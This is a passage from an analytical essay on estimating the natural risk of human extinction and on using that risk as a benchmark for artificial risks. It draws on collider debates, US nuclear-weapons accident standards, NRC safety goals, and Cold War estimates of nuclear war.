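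The lifespans of these extinct relatives provide a more direct comparison. The median hominin species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. If the risk was constant, these lifespans correspond to extinction rates of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year. Modern humans probably drove some of those species to extinction, so the natural rate may have been lower.

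Estimates for mammals vary more widely. The highest that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. Another fossil estimate is less than a quarter of that, and a DNA-based method, which other researchers have criticised, gives a far lower rate. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but they also have large bodies and long generations, which sometimes go with a higher risk.

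All of these rates are well below the bounds based on 200,000 years of survival. The highest mammal rate is above the genus-based figure of 1 in 870,000, so the genus-based figure is better treated as a plausible estimate than as a firm ceiling.

### Whether survivors can learn from their survival

Humanity's record of survival may be worthless as evidence about natural extinction risk, because anyone who looks back will find that their species has survived, however dangerous the natural world is. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, quotes a strong form of this objection from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote in 2010 that historical estimates of an event's probability deserve no confidence when the event would certainly have wiped out humanity.

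Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this could make. They supposed that after modern humans appeared, some further step, such as the development of language, writing or science, had to happen before anyone could study the past. They then recalculated how likely a 200,000-year record would be at each extinction rate, counting only the histories in which this step came before extinction.

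In the simplest model, the step has the same chance of happening each year. The correction is negligible if the step usually comes quickly, and it grows toward a limit as the typical wait gets longer. At that limit, the chance of a record of at least *T* years rises from e⁻ᵐᵀ to (1 + *mT*)e⁻ᵐᵀ, which loosens the 1-in-87,000 bound to about 1 in 51,000 and the 1-in-14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000.

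Survivorship bias only partly weakens the evidence from humanity's long survival, because any scientists in a dangerous world would probably have appeared early. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, while science typically takes a million years to develop. In most histories, humanity dies out first. In the rare histories where science develops before extinction, it does so after about 1,000 years, because hardly anyone survives much longer. Scientists in such a world would look back on a past of about 1,000 years, so a past of 200,000 years is still good evidence that our world is not so dangerous.

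This reasoning fails if observers cannot appear early. If science always took exactly 195,000 years to develop, every scientist would find a record of human survival at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years would be informative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timetable implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). The researchers ask why anyone who believes in such a fluke should consider unusually fast scientific development even less likely.

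They also tried less extreme models, in which observers appear only after a series of chance steps. For a 200,000-year survival record to be typical with an extinction rate at their most cautious bound, the model needed 16 steps. Observers then had less than a 0.02% chance of appearing within the first 100,000 years, which they thought was far too low.

Their archaeological evidence against a rigid timetable is suggestive but limited. Modern behaviour, such as symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. So one step towards science could have come much earlier than it did in most places, but the later steps may have depended on the climate. Baum notes that the favourable climate of the past 10,000 years may have been crucial for the rise of civilisation.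 Modern humans had lived through only one earlier such warm period, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If farming required one, observers had only one earlier chance to appear.

Thomas argues that no correction is needed. People who know that they live 200,000 years into human history learn nothing more from discovering that humanity has never gone extinct. But living so late is itself evidence that the risk is low, because it would be very unlikely if the risk were high. He thinks advocates of a correction overlook this.

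Thomas illustrates the mistake with a fishing net. If a net has six-inch holes, a catch of large fish is no evidence about the number of small fish in the pond. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas also imagines a historian on Mars, whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She can estimate the risk from Earth's records in the ordinary way, and Thomas sees no reason for a human with the same records to reach a different answer.

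The practical stakes are small unless one believes in something close to a fixed timetable. If Thomas is right, the original bounds stand, and if he is wrong, the simplest model loosens them by less than a factor of two. The extinction rates of other mammals are also largely free of the problem, since their deaths did not prevent anyone from counting them. (The same dispute recurs over the Cold War, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to discuss it.)

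### A bound from the age of the Earth

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for other evidence because they were concerned about survivorship bias. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), they considered natural events that would destroy a planet or permanently sterilise it, including the disasters feared at Brookhaven: strangelets, black holes, and vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space into a more stable state.

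Most events that could destroy the Earth would leave traces elsewhere. No planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and many stars have survived for more than 10 billion. Vacuum decay is the exception because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe the places it had already destroyed.

To bound the rate of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Astronomers have estimated how many habitable planets formed at each stage of cosmic history. If vacuum decay strikes a region of space once every τ years on average, the chance that the region lasts until time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). If τ were small, few regions would have lasted long enough to form a planet as late as the Earth, and nearly all observers would live on older planets.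 Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied the planet formation estimates by this survival probability and calculated how unusual the Earth's formation date would be for each value of τ. They ruled out values below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence, and their headline bound is at most one catastrophe per billion years.

That bound is more than 10,000 times stricter than the 1 in 87,000 from human survival, but it covers a much narrower class of events. An asteroid that killed every human but left other life to recover would not count, so it is not a bound on the natural human extinction rate. It also excludes any catastrophe that people caused with technology.

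Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the calculation works only for catastrophes that could strike before a planet exists. If a hazard threatens planets only after they form, as asteroids do, late planets are as likely as early ones to survive long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's formation date provides no information about the hazard. This objection is right for most of the scenarios on the list. Vacuum decay is an exception because it would destroy a region of space whether or not the region contained planets, and the extended version of the paper relies on the formation date mainly for this case.

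Tegmark and Bostrom also used their result to bound the risk from particle accelerators. They assumed that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which gave a risk of at most 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replied that on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, nature produces them only 10 times as often. That would weaken the bound to 1 in 10 billion a year, even if the rest of the argument were sound.

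### Asteroids

The other approach is to add up known hazards, of which asteroids are the best understood. Kent used a 1994 review by Chapman and Morrison, which estimated that a body 10 km across, about the size of the asteroid that struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. He thought that such an impact would very plausibly kill everyone, and he allowed another factor of ten for uncertainty, which gave a yearly extinction risk between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

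More recent figures are close to his for the long run but much lower for the near future. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the paper on humanity's survival, gives them in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting the Earth in an average century at 1 in 1.5 million, or 1 in 150 million a year. But astronomers have found four asteroids of this size with orbits near the Earth's and think there are no others. None of the four will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, so Ord puts the risk for the coming century at about a hundredth of the average, or roughly 1 in 15 billion a year.

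Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. The higher one is the rate of such impacts over geological time, while the lower one accounts for what astronomers know about the asteroids now in orbit. Better telescopes have lowered the probability that people should assign to an impact, but they haven't changed how often asteroids hit the Earth. Telescopes may not help much if a large asteroid does turn up on a collision course. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on one big enough to threaten humanity.

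The result also depends on how large an asteroid would have to be to cause human extinction. Objects at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and those at least 1 km across about once every 500,000 years. If a 5 km asteroid were enough to kill everyone, the long-run risk would be about 17 times Kent's upper figure. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) gives a 1 in 120,000 chance that an object more than 1 km across will hit Earth in the coming century. He adds that some scholars expect groups of people to survive even a 10 km impact.

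### Volcanoes, exploding stars and the total

Very large volcanic eruptions are far more common than large impacts. The sulphur they put into the upper atmosphere cools the climate, which could cause famine. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, estimates of how often an eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 1.1 million years to once in 17,000 years. The higher frequency is slightly below their most cautious bound of 1 in 14,000, although they write that it exceeds that bound.

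These eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years, which is more often than the extinction bound of 1 in 87,000 per year. The two figures are consistent because most of these eruptions would leave survivors. Modern humans have lived through about twelve. If each had carried more than about an 18% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been below 10%.

Some researchers once thought that the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago nearly caused human extinction. It was the largest eruption of the past two million years, and they connected it with a sharp fall in the human population. Later evidence points to a milder event. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no fall in numbers at that time. Baum notes that an early climate model had the world cooling by 8 to 17°C, while in a more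 recent one the parts of Africa where people lived cooled by less than 4°C.

Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that last for hundreds of thousands of years, are a more serious threat to whole species. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they probably contributed to three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they begin only about once every 20 to 30 million years. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts close enough to damage the ozone layer severely are rarer, occurring once every 250 to 500 million years.

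Mass extinctions provide a rough check on the list because they include disasters with unknown causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Not every mass extinction would have killed a species as widespread as humans, though humans could also die out in a disaster that spared most other species.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. An 80,000 Hours interview lists his estimates for natural risks as 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes and 1 in a billion for exploding stars. Together they come to about 1 in 10,000 a century, or 1 in a million a year. This total excludes natural pandemics, which the interview groups with the risks from human activity. Ord puts them at another 1 in 10,000, which would double the total. His figures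 also include a permanent collapse of civilisation, so they are slightly broader than extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

Supervolcanoes make up about 99% of Ord's total. If Toba-class eruptions happen every 17,000 years, his figure implies that about one in 60 would end in existential catastrophe. His supervolcano estimate is one of the least certain on the list, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt whether a single eruption could wipe out humanity. Without supervolcanoes, the total would be about 1 in 100 million a year.

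### A different humanity from the one that survived

All the bounds from the survival record depend on the assumption that natural hazards are no more dangerous to people now than they were to their ancestors. Baum rejects this because the population exposed to these hazards has changed greatly over 200,000 years, even though the hazards themselves have changed little. Early humans found their own food in small groups, whereas billions of people now depend on electricity and global trade.

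Solar storms are his clearest example. One in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often such a strong storm occurs range from once a century to once in 500 years. Humanity has lived through hundreds of them, and they did practically no harm before the industrial age. But this experience doesn't show how well a modern country would cope if one damaged its power grid.

Natural events could also lead people to use their weapons. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space hit the atmosphere or the ground and prompted some military reaction. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Cities and air travel also make it easier for diseases to spread. In the distant past, a deadly disease might have killed one isolated group without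 spreading further or leaving a trace for archaeologists to find. Modern medicine reduces the danger, however, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause extinction by itself.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make a natural hazard worse, and they use their bounds to calculate by how much. For a natural disease to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 on the most cautious bound, or 870 on the strictest. The researchers would attribute most of such a risk to human activity. Their bounds cover only causes that do not depend on technology, so Baum's examples do not refute them, but the examples do show that the bounds may understate the danger that people now face from asteroids, storms and disease.

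Baum also objects that the record is about extinction, while a permanent collapse of civilisation might be nearly as bad. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, so the survival formula with *T* = 10,000 gives a weak upper bound of about 1 in 4,300 a year at the 10% level. Using the 200 years of industrial society would give an even weaker bound of 1 in 87.

How much Baum's objection matters depends on whether the survivors of a collapse would rebuild. Ord and Bostrom think they very probably would, while Baum is less confident. He agrees that frequent, unsurvivable natural disasters are very unlikely given how long humans have lasted. He suspects that the risks of collapse are large but does not estimate them. His objection is therefore a reason not to apply the extinction figures to collapse, but it does not show that the risk of collapse is high.

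### From 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 15 billion

People who compare an artificial risk with "the natural risk" could mean any of the figures below, which differ by a factor of up to a million. The bounds from human survival are among the highest because the record is short. At the 10% level, humans would have to survive for 230 million years before their record alone could lower the bound to 1 in 100 million per year, the rate for large asteroids. The gap between the survival bounds and the asteroid rate is therefore not evidence of undiscovered hazards.

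| Meaning of "natural risk" | Kind of figure | Probability per year | Probability per century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any natural cause, almost certainly below | Bound from 200,000 years of survival | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Extinction from any natural cause, probably below | Bound from 200,000 years of survival | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Extinction from any natural cause | Best guess from 200,000 years of survival | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
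| Extinction from any natural cause, probably below | Bound from 2 million years of *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Existential catastrophe from asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes or exploding stars | Ord's estimates, added together | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Impact of a 10 km asteroid, long-run average | Estimate used by Kent | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Extinction from a 10 km asteroid | Lower end of Kent's range | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
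| Permanent sterilisation of the Earth | Bound from the Earth's formation date | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Impact of a 10 km asteroid in the coming century | Estimate after astronomical surveys | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 150 million |

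## Natural risk as a standard: arguments for and against

Using the natural extinction rate as a standard relies on the argument that a new risk is acceptable because people already face a larger one. Kent calls this the argument of dominant risk and distinguishes four versions of it. In the broadest version, a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than existing risks, including human-made ones such as nuclear war. A narrower version counts only natural risks that are currently unavoidable. Each of these also has a stricter form, in which the new risk must be "very small" compared with the existing ones.

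The choice of version makes a large difference. Suppose humanity faces a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of extinction, mostly of its own making, and unavoidable natural hazards contribute 1 in 1 million. The broadest version would accept a new risk of just under 1 in 10,000 a year, and the narrower one just under 1 in 1 million. If "very small" means a thousandth, the stricter forms would allow 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 billion, respectively.

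If the comparison includes artificial risks, then the more dangerous people have already made the world, the more danger they are allowed to add. Limiting the comparison to natural risks avoids this odd result, which is probably why people at the colliders did so.

### The asteroid test

Kent considered large asteroids the greatest known natural extinction risk that anyone could estimate reasonably well. The asteroid test uses the lower end of his range for that risk, about 1 in a billion a year. An artificial extinction risk passes the test if it is below that figure or, in the stricter form, very small compared with it.

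In February 2000, W. Pratt and colleagues discussed a version of the test in a Brookhaven memo to T. Ludlam and John Marburger, the laboratory's director. According to Kent, several people who helped make policy at Brookhaven and CERN considered the test as a possible justification for the collider bounds.

An argument from these bounds alone would have been weak, because most of them fail the test. The main supernova bound, 2 in 100 million over ten years, is 1 in 500 million a year, twice the limit of 1 in 1 billion. The most cautious Moon bound, 1 in 1 million a year, is a thousand times the limit. Only the least cautious Moon bound passes, at 1 in 500 billion. The true risk may have been zero, but anyone relying on the bounds alone would have needed a looser test, such as the upper end of Kent's asteroid range, 1 in 100 million. Even then, the main supernova bound would have been the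 only additional one to pass.

### Accidental nuclear explosions and natural disasters

The US military had used a similar argument nearly fifty years earlier. In June 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development completed a study of how often the country could accept an accidental nuclear explosion. No public copy seems to exist, but a later military report, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), summarises its method. (People often call this the Sandia report, because the Project's field command was at Sandia Base in New Mexico.)

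The Army analysts listed the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years. For each, they worked out the size of nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property, then plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. They reasoned that because the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. They proposed limiting accidents to roughly the natural rate in wartime and about a tenth of it in peacetime. The table gives the peacetime limits and the chance of at least one accident in ten years if accidents happened at exactly those rates.

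| Size of explosion | Peacetime limit per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 | 0.3% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 2% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 8% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 39% |

The limits add up to about 0.06 explosions a year, or one every 17 years. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analysts adopted most of them but rejected the limit in the last row. They thought a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a small nuclear explosion was too low, and tightened the requirement until the chance was about 95%. So even people who had accepted the natural rate as a standard abandoned it where they disliked the result.

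They also doubted that the public would accept the comparison. People tend to treat natural disasters as "tragic but unavoidable", they wrote, but would probably blame an accidental nuclear explosion on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists.

### Hellman's extension to nuclear war

*Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, by Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, applies the same reasoning to nuclear war. Hellman assumed that the Army meant to allow as many expected deaths from nuclear accidents as from natural disasters. Severe weather kills a little over 500 Americans a year and earthquakes add only a few, so he used 500 as a round figure.

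If a full-scale nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, limiting expected deaths to 500 a year requires an annual probability of at most 1 in 200,000, or 0.0005%. For a terrorist nuclear attack that killed 100,000 people, the limit would be 1 in 200 a year. In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman wrote that the risk of full-scale war appeared to be at least 100 times too high by this standard. He added that he did not necessarily agree with the standard.

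Hellman also questioned the Army's numbers. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the largest bombs corresponds to 500 expected deaths a year only if one such explosion would kill 50 million people, about a third of the US population at the time. He called this "ridiculously high" and suspected sloppy work.

However, the fault may lie in his assumption. The peacetime limits were only about a tenth of the natural rate, which reduces the 50 million to 5 million. The 500 deaths also have to cover all six sizes of explosion, not just the largest. If each size accounts for a sixth of them, the largest bomb would kill about 800,000 people, which is believable. Using a tenth of the natural rate would also make the limit for full-scale war ten times stricter than Hellman's, at 1 in 2 million a year.

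The same method can give a limit for extinction, though neither the Army nor Hellman calculated one. Natural disasters kill about 500 of some 340 million Americans a year, or about 1 in 680,000. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause the same expected number of American deaths a year if its annual probability were 1 in 680,000. That limit is nearly 1,500 times higher than the asteroid test's, although both are based on natural hazards.

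The gap arises because ordinary floods and storms kill far more people on average than large asteroids do. A 1-in-a-billion yearly risk of extinction amounts to 8 expected deaths a year worldwide. If only the number of deaths matters, there is no reason to prefer the asteroid figure. But anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many disasters, because it also ends the human future, should compare extinction risks only with other extinction risks.

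In a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman wrote that a yearly nuclear war risk of 1 in 100 million would be acceptable, and noted that this is comparable to the probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact. This threshold is 500 times stricter than the limit he had derived from the Army's criterion. He didn't argue for it, and needed only a figure that few people would find alarming to contrast with his own estimate of about 1% a year.

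### A thousandth of the background risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a stricter form of the argument, in which the new risk must be very small compared with existing ones. It issued preliminary safety goals in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986 after an evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), the policy was that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants.

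The NRC defined "significant" with two numerical objectives. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from other accidents Americans generally face. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If, say, other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first objective allows an annual prompt-death risk of 1 in 2 million. Many people in the industry thought 1% would have been more appropriate.

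The goals are only a partial precedent for the natural benchmark. The accidents in the first comparison include car crashes and other human-made dangers, so the NRC was comparing reactors with existing risks in general rather than with natural risks alone. The goals were also not regulations, and mainly influenced how the NRC decides whether to require changes to existing plants. They do not cover some of its other concerns, such as worker protection and the environment.

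Still, 0.1% is a rare official definition of "very small." The table below applies it to some of the previous section's estimates of natural risk. This is an illustration, because the NRC did not write its goals with extinction in mind. Expected deaths are calculated for a population of 8 billion.

| Measure of natural risk | Natural risk per year | A thousandth of it | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
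| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound from 200,000 years of survival (10% level) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 87 million | 92 |
| Best guess from 200,000 years of survival | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 600 million | 13 |
| Ord's estimates, added together | 1 in 1 million | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Impact of a 10 km asteroid, long-run average | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |
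| Impact of a 10 km asteroid in the coming century | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 15 trillion | 0.0005 |

A thousandth of Ord's total happens to equal the limit set by the ordinary asteroid test. The asteroid-based limits keep expected deaths well below one, as Kent requires before calling a risk negligible. None of them is nearly as strict as his radiation-based ceiling of 1 in a quadrillion.

The first row shows why an upper bound on natural risk makes a poor benchmark. A shorter record gives a higher bound, so a limit based on the bound becomes looser the less we know about natural risk. A cautious regulator would instead compare a high estimate of the new risk with a low estimate of the natural one.

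### Reasons to accept the standard

The main attraction of the natural benchmark is that it is based on physical evidence, from craters, fossils and telescopes, that existed before anyone proposed a collider. Scientists who want to run an experiment cannot easily adjust the asteroid rate in their own favour, whereas a cost-benefit analysis requires them to put a value on their own work.

The benchmark is also politically neutral, unlike the Cold War benchmark. People who disagree about whether nuclear deterrence was wise can still agree on how often asteroids hit the Earth. Asteroids also threaten every country, so an international body could use the figure without adopting one country's safety rules. But only the measurement is neutral. Someone still has to choose whether to count asteroids alone or all natural hazards, and whether to set the limit at the whole natural risk or a thousandth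 of it. These choices change the limit far more than most disputes about the data do.

A third argument is that a risk below the natural rate makes little difference to humanity's prospects. Suppose the natural risk is 1 in 1 million a year and nothing else threatens us, so that humanity can expect to last about a million years. An experiment that carries a 1-in-a-billion risk for one year then shortens that expected future by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. But an artificial risk equal to the natural rate would halve the expected future to 500,000 years if it continued indefinitely. The argument therefore supports the "very small" forms of the standard much better than the others.

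Nine hours of all human life is still a large loss if it brings no benefit, but one can easily imagine an experiment worth more than that. The larger weakness is that the calculation leaves out other artificial risks. If these are already high, humanity's expected future is shorter, so each new risk destroys less of it and looks more acceptable.

Supporters can also appeal to consistency. People put little effort into reducing natural extinction risks, so it would be odd for them to put great effort into reducing an artificial risk of the same size. But people may be neglecting the natural risks, as Zeckhauser and Viscusi's work on society's uneven reactions to risk would suggest. Consistency would then be a reason to do more about natural risks such as asteroids, which astronomers have searched for.

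The Army argued that because the nation had survived natural disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at the same rate. This reasoning does not carry over to extinction. A country can recover from losing a town to a flood, so fifty years of floods are some evidence of what it can bear. Humanity has never gone through an extinction, so its long survival shows that such events are rare but gives no reason to think it could bear more of them.

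### Kent's industry

Kent rejects the argument from dominant risk. He asks why one risk, which may already be distressingly high, should justify another that people could easily avoid. Everyone now alive will very probably die within about 120 years, and most would die of natural causes even if they faced no other danger. But if an industry killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk, Kent expects that nobody would have much sympathy for the defence that these deaths were too few to notice among natural deaths.

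His example also counts against the stricter forms of the standard. If 6 billion people die over 120 years, at least 50 million die in an average year. 10,000 deaths is 0.02% of that, so the industry would easily pass a 0.1% rule.

A defender of the natural-risk standard could answer that society tolerates industries that kill people, and that the NRC's goals allow a reactor to add a small risk for its neighbours. This is true, but society accepts any risk from reactors because they generate electricity. The comparison with other accidents only helps to decide how much risk is too much. If reactors produced nothing, adding even 0.1% to their neighbours' risk of dying in an accident would be indefensible.

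A better reply gives up the claim that natural risk justifies anything. Regulators cannot examine every remote possibility, so they need a threshold below which they stop looking, and a small fraction of the natural rate is a sensible choice. The benchmark would then serve only to identify which risks deserve attention. With a well-designed threshold, regulators would still examine Kent's industry, because it would cause 10,000 deaths a year. They might ignore a risk limited to 1 in 100 billion a year, which amounts to less than one expected death a decade.

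A filter still has to account for how easily people could remove the risk. For example, in 1957 the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project set a design goal of a 1 in 100 million chance per nuclear weapon of an accidental explosion from random component failure in storage. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee on atomic weapons, demanded 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, although natural disasters had not become rarer. Once designers meet a standard based only on the natural rate, it gives them no reason to make a further improvement like this.

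### A benchmark that moves

The asteroid test assumes that nobody can prevent asteroid impacts, or that the risk is too small to be worth the trouble. Kent objected in 2003 that neither assumption is safe, because impacts were avoidable with current and foreseeable technology and people were seriously considering countermeasures. If humanity could remove the asteroid risk but chose not to, that risk would no longer be an unavoidable baseline for judging other risks.

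The evidence on deflection is less favourable than Kent suggested, because according to Ord no proposed method would work on an asteroid that large. But the benchmark has fallen even without deflection, because astronomers' surveys have lowered the estimated risk for the coming century to about 1 in 15 billion a year. The same collider, with a yearly risk of 1 in 2 billion, would pass the original test but fail one that used the new figure.

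The benchmark may reasonably tighten as natural risks fall, since people often demand more safety as they become safer. But it can also loosen. Suppose astronomers discovered a 10 km asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within the next century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. The test would then accept artificial risks 100,000 times higher than before, at a time when humanity could least tolerate additional risk.

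Using the long-run asteroid rate would keep the benchmark stable, since new discoveries barely change that rate. But the benchmark would then no longer measure a danger people face, so it would no longer support the argument that a new risk adds little to the existing danger.

If asteroids became avoidable and were removed from the list, the standard could become looser. The largest unavoidable natural hazard would then probably be supervolcanoes. Using Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1 million a year, the limit would be a thousand times looser than the asteroid test. The limit would change again if the volcanologists who doubt that an eruption could kill everyone are right.

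### How many activities may use the allowance

The most serious practical problem with the argument from dominant risk may be that it applies to each new activity separately. If ten activities each add a risk just below the natural rate, humanity faces nearly eleven times the natural risk, even though each activity met the standard. The problem is worse in the broadest version of the argument, where each accepted risk becomes part of the existing total and the next risk may be as large as that total. Accepting ten risks, each as large as allowed, would raise the annual total from 1 in 1 million to roughly 1 in 1,000.

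The reactor goals mostly avoid this problem because they apply to the people near each plant. Two plants in different states have different neighbours, so each can impose its full 0.1% without adding to the risk faced by the other's neighbours. Extinction risks from different activities all fall on everyone, so they add up.

Limiting each activity to 0.1% of the natural risk slows the accumulation of risk, since a thousand activities at the limit would only double the natural risk. Defenders can also argue that very few activities carry any serious risk of extinction. But someone also has to decide what counts as one activity. A laboratory could divide a risky programme into ten experiments that each pass, or treat every year of operation as a new decision.

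The obvious remedy is to set one allowance for everything and divide it up. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project did this for nuclear weapons. If the country accepts *K* accidents a year with weapons of a certain size and has *n* such weapons, each of which lasts *L* years, then the acceptable probability per weapon over its life is

*P* = *K* × *L* / *n*.

The actual number of weapons is secret, but suppose there were 1,000 bombs of over 10 megatons, each with a life of ten years. With *K* at 1 in 100,000, the limit for each bomb would be 1 in 10 million, which happens to match the report's general design goal. Doubling the stockpile would halve the limit for each bomb.

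Without a rule like this, a limit can seem much stricter than it is. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons in the 1960s. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident during its lifetime, the chance of at least one such explosion was about 3%.

The military could divide its allowance because one government owned all the weapons and knew how many there were. Extinction risks come from the activities of different countries and companies, including activities that do not exist yet, and no international body has the power to divide an allowance among them. If the first applicants took the whole allowance, later ones would get nothing, even if their work was more valuable.

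### What a benefit is worth

An asteroid impact benefits no one. The rate of impacts depends on how many large rocks cross the Earth's path, so it carries no information about how much risk people would accept in return for something they want. Starr's method has problems, but unlike the natural benchmark, it was at least an attempt to connect the risks people accept with what they gain.

The asteroid test treats trivial and valuable activities alike. An activity with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 2 billion passes whether it might cure a disease or would only save a company some money. The test can also forbid activities that make humanity safer. Suppose a vaccine programme carried a 1-in-500-million yearly risk of causing extinction but lowered the extinction risk from natural pandemics by 1 in 10 million. The programme would fail the test, although stopping it would make extinction more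 likely.

Reading the benchmark as a filter answers part of this objection. If it only identifies risks too small to need examination, a risk above it may still be tolerable, provided someone shows that the benefits are large enough. The vaccine programme would exceed the benchmark but pass the closer examination. That examination would need another standard, however, because the natural rate would only determine which risks to examine.

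The natural rate could also serve as a ceiling, and the 1957 report comes close to using it as one. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analysts concluded that the possibility of an accidental explosion was "not acceptable unless necessary to provide for an adequate national defense". They derived their limits from natural disasters and described them as the highest the country could accept in peacetime. For weapons ready for use, they allowed the full natural rate, ten times the peacetime figure, because the country needed to be able to retaliate.

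Using the natural rate as a ceiling on necessary risks is more defensible than treating it as permission to impose any risk below it, since a company could not then impose an extinction risk, however small, merely to save money. It would also answer Kent's complaint about easily avoidable risks, if "necessary" means that no safer alternative exists. But a fixed ceiling would still block the vaccine programme, and the factor of ten that the analysts allowed for military need was not derived from any natural hazard.

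## Estimating the risk of nuclear war in the Cold War

Craters and fossils record natural hazards over millions of years, but the record of nuclear confrontation is less than a century long. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly, and no state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since. That record is consistent with either a very low risk or a moderate risk and some luck. To distinguish between these, researchers study crises and false alarms that might have led to war, model the steps by which they could have done so, and ask experts for their judgement.

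Estimates also differ in their definition of nuclear war, which may be the use of a single weapon, a full-scale war between the superpowers, or any nuclear attack that kills more than a given number of people. Many published figures are for the years since the Cold War, or for the future, rather than for the Cold War itself.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American leaders learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, later wrote that the president had put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

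Other people in the same meetings disagreed, and Hellman (2020) collects their estimates in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at 1 in 100. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared he would not survive the week.

In Sorensen's account, Kennedy did not specify what kind of war he meant. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students, accepts that Kennedy could have meant a conventional war. But Kennedy told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests that he feared a nuclear attack on the city.

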